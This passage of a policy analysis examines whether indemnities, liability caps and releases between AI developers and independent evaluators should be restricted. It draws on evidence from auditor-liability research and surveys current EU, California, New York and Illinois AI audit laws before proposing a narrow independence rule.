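A rule that makes a clause void is easy to enforce because a regulator doesn't have to find the clause. But it works only if someone wants to escape the clause. A house buyer who has lost $10,000 will readily ask a court to ignore a liability cap, but a developer that wants to keep a lenient evaluator might honour a void indemnity anyway. The insurance regulators' approach works better in that case because the auditor can lose its status for making the agreement, whether or not the client ever pays, though the regulator has to find out about the agreement first.

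### Does lower liability make auditors less careful?

Most of the evidence comes from changes in the law that made auditors harder to sue, not from contract clauses. Researchers often measure the effect of these changes using going-concern opinions, in which an auditor warns that a company may not survive the coming year. Managers dislike these warnings because they can frighten lenders and customers, and an auditor that gives one may lose the client.

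The US Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 made it harder for investors to bring class actions and in many cases limited auditors to paying for their own share of the blame. A study of companies that went bankrupt before and after the act, summarised in the Journal of Accountancy, found that auditors were less likely after 1995 to have warned that these companies might fail. Because all the companies did fail, a missing warning could be counted as a mistake, at least in hindsight. But the study did not include companies that survived, so it could not show whether auditors also gave fewer false alarms, which would have been an improvement.

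The act's effects are also hard to separate from those of other events. *Auditor Settlements of Securities Class Actions* (2017) points out that a year before the act, the Supreme Court had ruled that investors could not sue auditors for aiding and abetting fraud under the main securities fraud rule. Both changes reduced auditors' exposure, so a study that compares the years before and after 1995 may capture some of the effect of each. The economy was also growing quickly in the late 1990s, and auditors may honestly have been more optimistic. Lee and Mande found in 2003 that after the act, clients of the largest audit firms made more use of accounting adjustments that can inflate profits. This is consistent with auditors having become less strict, but the finding has the same timing problem.

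Differences between states provide a better test. *State Liability Regimes within the United States and Auditor Reporting* examines two sudden changes that made it much harder for people other than the client to sue an auditor for negligence, in California in 1992 and New Jersey in 1995. It compares the change in auditors' opinions on companies in those states with the change elsewhere over the same period, which removes the effect of national events such as the 1995 act if those affected all states similarly. Auditors in California and New Jersey became significantly less likely to give modified opinions, which include going-concern warnings. Since only two states changed their law, something else in their economies could still have contributed, but it would have had to happen in each state at about the time its law changed.

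A third set of results covers the period after the Supreme Court's 2008 *Stoneridge* decision, which further limited investors' claims against companies and advisers that played a secondary part in a fraud. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Has Decreased Litigation Risk Changed U.S. Audit Firm Behavior?* (2023), the four largest audit firms then became more willing to accept clients at high risk of litigation, and less likely to drop them. These clients paid lower fees and received fewer going-concern warnings. The financial crisis began at about the same time, which makes the results harder to interpret, though one would expect a crisis to produce more warnings. The combination of riskier clients and fewer warnings is worrying, though it isn't necessarily bad that risky companies found auditors more easily.

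The three legal changes happened at different times, and auditors gave fewer warnings after each, so liability probably affects what auditors are willing to report. It is less certain that the extra warnings before the changes were useful, because an auditor that fears lawsuits may also warn about healthy companies to protect itself.

One study supports the opposite argument, that clients will demand careful work if they have to bear the loss. Park's *Relative Liability Exposure for Negligence and Financial Reporting Quality* examines what happened when some states rejected the "audit interference rule" between 2000 and 2015. Under that rule, an auditor can use its client's negligence as a defense only if the negligence interfered with the audit. Without the rule, a careless client may recover less from a careless auditor. Companies in the states that rejected the rule paid higher audit fees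 and were less likely to have to correct their published accounts.

This resembles the earlier case of a developer that pays for extra tests because it has promised to cover the evaluator's losses. But the study can't show that a full indemnity would have the same effect, because the auditors could still be held liable. Fewer corrections could also mean that companies and auditors found fewer of their errors, although the higher fees make better audits the more plausible explanation.

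Louis, Pearson and colleagues (2019) come closest to testing the clauses themselves, in *The Effects of the Extant Clauses Limiting Auditor Liability on Audit Fees*. They found that companies whose contracts limited the auditor's liability paid lower audit fees, and found no evidence of worse financial reporting. They concluded that regulators' and shareholders' opposition to the clauses was probably unwarranted.

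This study is the best evidence for allowing such clauses, but it probably doesn't apply to the strongest ones. Most of the terms American public companies disclosed in 2006 concerned punitive damages or alternative dispute resolution, and under those terms an auditor still had to pay for any real loss its negligence caused. Because of the SEC's position, there are also few full indemnities at public companies to study. Companies also choose whether to accept a clause, and those with reliable accounts may have been more willing to accept one. The study is a good reason to doubt that every limit on liability damages an audit, but it is much weaker evidence about the effects of a promise to pay for all of an evaluator's mistakes.

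### What carries over to AI testing

The findings on going-concern warnings are probably the most relevant to AI evaluators. Like a going-concern warning, a report that a model is dangerous is a matter of judgement, can cost the client a lot of money, and may lose the evaluator its next contract. If auditors gave fewer warnings when they became harder to sue, an evaluator with a full indemnity might be slower to report a danger when the evidence was ambiguous.

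But the size of the effect depends on how much reason the evaluator had to fear a lawsuit. An auditor in New Jersey in 1994 could realistically expect a lender to sue it over a careless report. Many AI evaluators have less reason to fear a lawsuit, so an indemnity would remove less of their motivation to be careful. The results after *Stoneridge* come from the four largest accounting firms, which have far more to lose than a small nonprofit evaluator, so those results would better indicate what a large audit firm might do if it started evaluating AI models.

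Britain's experience is a weaker guide to what developers would agree to without a ban. A British public company must ask its shareholders to approve a cap, which gives up part of the company's own claim against the auditor. A developer can sign an indemnity in private and pays nothing unless an outsider makes a claim. British auditors were also competing with rivals that accepted unlimited liability. A developer may have less choice if it needs one of the few evaluators able to test for a particular danger. Disclosure to shareholders may also have discouraged caps in Britain, whereas evaluators' contracts are mostly secret.

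Auditors' difficulty buying insurance may be a warning for AI evaluators. Deloitte told the Competition Commission that large audit firms could buy ordinary commercial cover until the mid-1980s, after which it became increasingly expensive. The four largest firms now insure themselves partly through companies they own. One firm said no affordable policy would cover the largest possible losses, and that good audits were its best protection. A small evaluator can't set up its own insurer, so if commercial insurers refused to cover catastrophic AI losses, it might have to choose between an indemnity, a liability cap and turning down the work.

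*Sundance* suggests that American courts might reject a developer's attempt to blame its evaluator for harm caused by its own model. The developer built the model and decided to release it, so it would remain responsible for it, much as the shipowner remained responsible for its ship. The evaluator's fee may also be tiny compared with the loss. The evaluator's argument would be weaker against an outsider it knew would rely on its report, such as an insurer named in the contract, because that situation resembles *Otto Candies*.

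Hardly any of this evidence concerns harm caused by testing. The studies measure what auditors reported about their clients, so they can't show whether an indemnity would make an evaluator less likely to check that its test environment is disconnected from the internet. Clinical trials are a closer comparison for that risk.

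## Should regulators prohibit these clauses in AI testing?

Banning every indemnity, liability cap and release would probably make AI testing worse, because some of these clauses protect evaluators from developers that dislike their findings. The case is stronger for prohibiting developers from indemnifying evaluators for careless reports, at least when the evaluator is checking compliance with a safety law. No AI law identified so far prohibits this, although a California agency now has powers it could use to do so.

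### What AI law requires now

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a rule on who pays. The text in the European Commission's *Article 31* requires notified bodies, which certify some high-risk AI systems before developers can sell them, to take out appropriate liability insurance unless their national government assumes the liability. This requirement has applied since 2 August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 31*. It makes people harmed by careless certification more likely to collect damages, but it doesn't stop a developer from reimbursing the notified body for whatever the insurance leaves out. It also doesn't cover an evaluator that tests a chatbot for dangerous capabilities without certifying it.

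The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers the most advanced models. It is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act, as artificialintelligenceact.eu explains, and it requires signatories to use independent external evaluators. Technology's Legal Edge reports that this requirement survived earlier discussions about removing it. According to the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page on Kris Yotam's wiki, a developer is exempt if its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if it can't appoint a qualified evaluator. Neither account mentions indemnities or caps. But the second exemption is a reason to be careful about banning them, because if evaluators refused to work without an indemnity, developers might be able to skip outside testing and still comply with the code.

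In the US, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act do not appear to regulate evaluators' contracts. Both require large developers to describe how they use outside assessors. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, neither requires developers to hire any. California's governor approved SB 53 in September 2025 (California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025)). Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists the RAISE Act and a later New York law on developers' transparency and safety duties as enacted.

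Illinois was the first state to require independent audits in an AI law, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* prohibits a developer from hiring an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, and from making any payment depend on the audit's results. The act doesn't define "independent" or "financial interest", and it doesn't mention indemnities, liability caps or insurance.

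An ordinary indemnity might not break a restriction on auditors' financial interests or on payment that depends on results. A financial interest usually means something like shares or a loan, and an indemnity pays out when an outsider makes a claim, whatever the audit found. But an auditor owed a large sum under an indemnity is a creditor of the developer, which looks more like a financial interest. An indemnity that covered only favourable reports would also seem to tie payment to results.

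The enrolled text also limits the law's ban on false statements, and its penalties, to developers, so Illinois can't use the Act to fine an auditor for a careless or dishonest report. The Act preserves remedies under other laws, so an outsider could still sue the auditor for negligence if a court recognised a duty of care.

California passed two laws on AI auditors in 2026. According to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026), they create a registry of auditors and a framework for independent verification organisations, which are private bodies that assess AI systems. The registry law, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), prohibits anyone from conducting a "covered AI audit" from 2029 without registering. A covered audit assesses the controls, processes or systems that an AI model needs to comply with state law. An audit of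 whether a developer follows the safety framework it published under SB 53 would presumably count, but a test of whether a model can break into a bank might not.

Registered auditors may not have any "financial, business, employment, or other interest or relationship" that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. Reasonable pay alone doesn't count as such an interest. This rule is broader than the Illinois restriction and resembles the general standard from which the SEC's staff derived their position on indemnities. The state's Government Operations Agency can adopt further independence standards, so it could restrict indemnities without a new law.

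However, AB 1405 treats licensed accountants as meeting its independence standards, including any that the agency adds, if they follow their own professional rules. Those rules include the AICPA's code, which has been more lenient than the SEC about indemnities for managers' lies. An agency rule might therefore bind a specialist AI evaluator but not an accounting firm doing the same audit. The agency may be able to close this gap through the AICPA's code. The code takes account of regulators that both prohibit the companies they regulate from agreeing to certain indemnities and caps and disqualify auditors that have them (California CPA, 2025). California would therefore probably need to prohibit the developer from agreeing to the clause as well as disqualify the auditor.

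The companion law, SB 813, requires the agency to set up a system to select and regulate verification organisations by 2028. The official digest in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) mentions no rule on indemnities or liability caps. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both laws, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because it feared a separate Californian regime would fragment regulation. A Californian rule on contract terms would probably draw the same objection.

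Other proposals are less advanced. DLA Piper (2026) describes a discussion draft in Congress, the "Great American AI Act", under which the federal government would license the organisations that large developers hire as auditors. Fathom (2026), an organisation that promotes the idea, reports that Virginia has told a state commission to study a similar system and that Connecticut's legislature passed a voluntary pilot. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628* and a bill in the Minnesota Legislature would create licences for verification organisations, but neither was on Steptoe's list of enacted laws in August 2026.

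| Law or code | Status | Outside evaluation | Rule on who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 31 | Applies since August 2025 | Certification of some high-risk systems | Insurance, unless the state assumes liability |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Signatories must use evaluators, with two exemptions | None found |
| California SB 53 | Signed September 2025 | Developers describe how they use it | None found |
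| New York RAISE Act | Enacted | Developers describe how they use it | None found |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 2026; audits from 2028 | Annual independent audit | None, but no payment tied to results |
| California AB 1405 | Signed September 2026; registration from 2029 | Regulates auditors without requiring audits | None, but the agency can add independence standards |
| California SB 813 | Signed September 2026; framework due by 2028 | State selects verification organisations | None found |

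### Would a ban drive evaluators away?

The main argument against a ban is that it could leave the most dangerous models without a competent evaluator. Brundage and colleagues argue that, because the AI market is so large, auditors may face liability out of proportion to their fees and their contribution to the harm. An auditor might then rationally turn down the highest-risk systems, which most need independent assessment.

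A small evaluator has reason to worry about liability even if it works carefully. In the earlier example, an evaluator that ran all the extra tests still had a 4% chance of missing a danger that caused $5 million of harm. If it did ten such evaluations a year and was strictly liable, it would have about a one-in-three chance each year of facing at least one of these claims. An evaluator with $1 million could expect to go bankrupt within a few years. A negligence rule would help only if courts could recognise careful work, and even then the evaluator would have to pay its lawyers.

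If regulators banned these clauses, a commercial evaluator could raise its fee to cover the added liability, but a nonprofit that declines payment would have to ask its donors for the money or stop doing the work. A ban could therefore shift testing towards large accounting and consulting firms, which can survive a claim but may know less about AI. It could also reduce the number of evaluators that don't depend on developers for income.

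The effect might not be large. American bank regulators heard the same warning about auditors in 2006 and replied that most of the contracts they had reviewed contained no such clauses. Nobody knows whether this is also true of AI evaluators, because their contracts are mostly secret. If few evaluators have indemnities, a ban would do little harm but also little good, because most already work without this protection. If most have them, a ban could make evaluators more careful but might also cause many to leave. A regulator should find out how common these clauses are before banning them.

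The supply of assessors is already a problem in Europe. A European Commission document lists delays in designating conformity assessment bodies among the problems with implementing the AI Act. There is no evidence that the insurance requirement caused the delays, but regulators have less room to experiment with liability when there are few assessors.

### Safe harbours

Brundage and colleagues recommend targeted safe harbours that would protect auditors from account suspensions as well as lawsuits. The protection would apply only to auditors who test in good faith under disclosed rules, report problems responsibly and don't misuse sensitive information. An auditor might have to show after a dispute that it had met these conditions.

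A safe harbour of this kind would work much like a negligence rule with the standard of care written down in advance. It would protect auditors that followed established best practice, but not those that skipped the required tests. But AI evaluation has few established practices. Vague conditions would leave an auditor unsure whether it was protected until a court decided. If the conditions were precise but too easy to meet, an auditor could complete a checklist, ignore an obvious danger and still escape liability.

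Most of the research on safe harbours concerns people who test models without the developer's invitation. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reviewed the policies of seven major developers and found that none offered comprehensive protection to outside researchers. The developers' terms prohibited much of the testing that would reveal safety problems, including attempts to get around a model's safeguards. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour.

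Computer security offers a precedent. At a workshop covered in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council said that existing protections for security research should also cover risks such as discrimination and harmful outputs. He added that real examples of research prevented by legal fears would help make the case. His comment suggests that advocates had few such examples, which weakens both the argument for safe harbours and the argument that liability would drive evaluators away.

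An evaluator with a contract already has permission to test, so it mainly needs protection after it reports something unwelcome. Brundage, in *The Launch of AVERI*, supports safe harbours for auditors that "find things that companies don't want to hear about". Developers could provide much of this protection themselves by promising in the contract not to sue over findings made in good faith.

It also matters whom a safe harbour protects. *Liability Rules and Standards*, published by the US government's NTIA, notes that a safe harbour could protect either an AI company or an independent researcher. An early version of SB 813 would have protected developers. If a state-approved body had certified a model, courts would have presumed that its developer took reasonable care, and an injured person would have had to prove otherwise. The final digest doesn't include that provision.

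Protecting both sides at once could leave victims with almost nothing. If a statute capped the auditor's liability at its fee, victims would need to recover the rest of their loss from the developer, which they couldn't do if the developer were shielded too. Brundage and colleagues want safe harbours to avoid this gap, and they warn against giving developers "something for nothing" by shielding them in exchange for shallow audits.

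### Protection from developers and protection from outsiders

An evaluator is more independent if the developer promises not to sue over an honest report, because a small nonprofit might otherwise soften its report to avoid a lawsuit it would probably win. The promise does not reduce third parties' claims.

The developer's promise not to sue should not depend on what the evaluator's report concludes or on whether the developer approved its text. The developer should still be free to sue over a leak, a dishonest report or tests that the evaluator never ran.

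An earlier draft of AB 1405 would have let an auditor disclose confidential material to defend itself if the company it had audited sued it, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405*. The final law seems to contain neither that exception nor the confidentiality duty it applied to, so whether an auditor could disclose such material would depend on the contract.

This treatment of releases differs from the SEC's, under which an auditor can also lose its independence if a client releases it from liability. The difference is justified because shareholders rely on a company's audit, and managers who sign a release give up a claim that would have benefited those shareholders. An AI developer that commissions a safety test is mostly the subject of the report, and it is other people who need the report to be accurate. The case for restricting a release would be stronger if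 a hospital had hired the evaluator itself and relied on the report.

Protecting an evaluator from outsiders' claims over careless reports is harder to justify, because it gives the evaluator less reason to be careful and doesn't help it resist pressure from the developer.

A broad release can have the same effect as an indemnity, because it can stop a developer that has paid a victim from seeking contribution from the evaluator. A rule on indemnities has to cover such releases too, or the parties could avoid the rule by rewording the contract.

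### Six possible rules

The options have very different effects on the same claim. Suppose a hospital wins $5 million from an evaluator for ordinary negligence in a report, and the court doesn't hold the developer liable. The developer has promised the evaluator as much protection as each rule allows. The evaluator could be a paid auditor with annual revenue of $40 million, which can pay the whole claim, or an unpaid nonprofit that receives $4 million a year in donations and can pay only $1 million.

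| Rule | Paid auditor's loss | Nonprofit's loss | What the hospital gets after suing the nonprofit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | Nothing | Nothing | $5 million |
| Full ban | $5 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Loss of independent status, where the evaluator needs it | $5 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Ban limited to report error | $5 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Evaluator must bear losses up to 10% of its annual revenue | $4 million | $400,000 | $5 million |
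| Exceptions for gross negligence and dishonesty | Nothing | Nothing | $5 million |
| Public disclosure of terms | Nothing | Nothing | $5 million |

A full ban gives the paid auditor the strongest reason to be careful but costs the nonprofit's victim $4 million. It would also remove the promise not to sue over honest findings, and the protection that a small evaluator might need before agreeing to run a dangerous test. A developer could evade the ban fairly easily by honouring a void indemnity or reimbursing the evaluator under another name.

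Taking away the evaluator's independent status would be harder to evade, because the evaluator could lose its registration just for accepting the clause. California's registry would help with enforcement because the agency must provide a way to report misconduct by auditors, and auditors can't retaliate against employees who use it. But the agency must also give an auditor a reasonable opportunity to fix or contest a violation before removing the auditor from the registry, so an auditor might be able to keep an indemnity until somebody complained and then drop it. This approach would have little effect on voluntary testing. A nonprofit that tests unreleased models without needing any official status could keep its indemnity, and people it harmed could still collect from the developer.

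A ban limited to errors in reports would reduce the supply of evaluators less than a full ban, since developers could still cover accidents during dangerous tests. Some cases would be difficult, such as a faulty test environment that both damages a retailer's website and produces a wrong finding. The simplest solution is to look at how the claimant lost money. The ban would apply to the hospital's claim because the hospital relied on a finding, but not to the retailer's, since the retailer didn't rely on one. For claims like the hospital's, though, this rule has the same drawback as a full ban, because the nonprofit can't pay them in full.

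A minimum retained exposure avoids most of that problem. The evaluator has to bear the first part of the loss, and the developer can pay the rest. In the example, the paid auditor would keep $4 million at risk, enough to justify the cost of the extra tests in the earlier model. The nonprofit would keep only $400,000 at risk. That would justify about $24,000 of extra care under strict liability or $40,000 under negligence, so it might still skip the $200,000 tests on financial grounds. A higher minimum would give it a stronger incentive to test but might also close it down.

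The minimum should depend on the evaluator's total revenue, not its fee for the job, because otherwise an unpaid evaluator would have nothing at risk. A firm could reduce its minimum by signing contracts through a small subsidiary, so the calculation would need to include affiliated companies. The rule would also need to prohibit the developer from paying for insurance on the evaluator's share.

Mandatory exceptions for gross negligence and dishonesty would deter very few evaluators. They would change the law in places such as New York, where courts have enforced indemnities for gross negligence, but they wouldn't affect ordinary mistakes, which are probably more common. In the example, the paid auditor and the nonprofit would bear the loss only if a court found them reckless or dishonest, and the nonprofit's victim would then receive $1 million. The parties could often avoid that finding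 by settling the claim and treating the conduct as ordinary negligence.

Public disclosure is the cheapest option and would provide evidence that regulators currently lack. A disclosure rule would have to override confidentiality terms like the one in OpenAI's published excerpts. It would make evaluators more careful only if readers know how to use the information. A large insurer might give less weight to a report from an indemnified evaluator, but a small hospital probably wouldn't notice the indemnity. Disclosure could also help victims by showing them that someone with money had promised to pay. Some evaluators would dislike it because that might attract lawsuits. Evaluators could still hide an indemnity in a side letter, but a false disclosure would be easier to punish than a secret clause.

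None of these rules was designed with a government institute in mind, and most would affect one very little. If AISI lost an indemnity, the British Treasury could pay the hospital in full, but the staff who ran the tests wouldn't bear the loss. A minimum based on revenue would have the same problem. AISI doesn't need a private auditor's registration to do its work, so losing independent status would be little threat. Exceptions for gross negligence would mainly determine whether the developer or the taxpayer paid for the worst mistakes. Disclosure is the most useful of the six here, because legislators and the public could question an institute that had accepted money or protection from a company it was testing. A promise not to withdraw access after a critical report might matter more to the institute than any indemnity.

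### A narrow rule

The best option is probably a combination: an auditor should lose its independent status if the developer covers the first part of its liability for a careless report. The rule would apply only to audits of compliance with safety laws, such as those that Illinois will require and those that California will register. Here is an invented version:

> An auditor is not independent if the developer bears any of the auditor's retained liability, which is its liability for third parties' losses from a negligent audit report, up to 10% of the annual revenue of the auditor and its affiliates. A developer bears this liability if it indemnifies the auditor, gives up a right to contribution, pays for the auditor's insurance or makes any other payment because of a claim. A fee fixed before the audit does not count. An auditor is also not independent if the developer agrees to bear any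 liability for the auditor's gross negligence or dishonesty. The auditor must give the regulator a copy of every term that protects it from liability. This rule applies only to audits of compliance with AI safety law. It does not restrict a promise not to sue over findings made in good faith, payment of reasonable defence costs, or protection against harm caused during testing.

The 10% figure is illustrative. At 5%, the paid auditor in the example would have $2 million at risk, the minimum that would justify the extra tests under a negligence rule. At 25%, a single claim would take everything the nonprofit had. A regulator would also need to decide how the limit applies if several people make claims over one report.

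The rule allows the developer to pay defence costs because even a careful auditor can face an expensive lawsuit. British company law is stricter and lets a company cover these costs only after a successful defence. The British approach would give an auditor more reason to avoid lawsuits, but a small auditor might run out of money before it could win.

A developer could still pay the hospital in full and then collect the auditor's share. The hospital would get its money even if the auditor couldn't pay, and the auditor would still owe its share. But a developer on good terms with the auditor might not collect, so the regulator could require the auditor to report any claim and show that it had paid its share.

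Developers and evaluators could continue to share the cost of accidents during voluntary tests as they like, perhaps with the negligence exclusion that drug companies use. Those tests confer no official status, and the people they endanger need somebody who can pay. A regulator could still ask evaluators to disclose these terms.

The best objection to the rule is that the risk it addresses hardly exists. Courts may never hold an AI auditor liable to a hospital that read its report, and the Illinois law gives outsiders no new right to sue. Compliance audits are also further removed from any eventual harm than tests of the model itself. No published contract contains the clause that the rule would restrict. The rule could therefore make auditors only slightly more careful, while they raised their prices, or some stopped offering audits, because they feared an unlikely but ruinous claim. A regulator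 might improve audits more by checking a sample of them each year.

Supporters could reply that an auditor gives up very little if nobody can sue it, and that a clause is easier to prohibit before every contract contains it. This is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the restriction is urgent. California and Illinois could start with the part of the rule that requires auditors to hand over their liability terms. If those contracts contained few indemnities for careless reports, the states could leave the rest of the rule unused.
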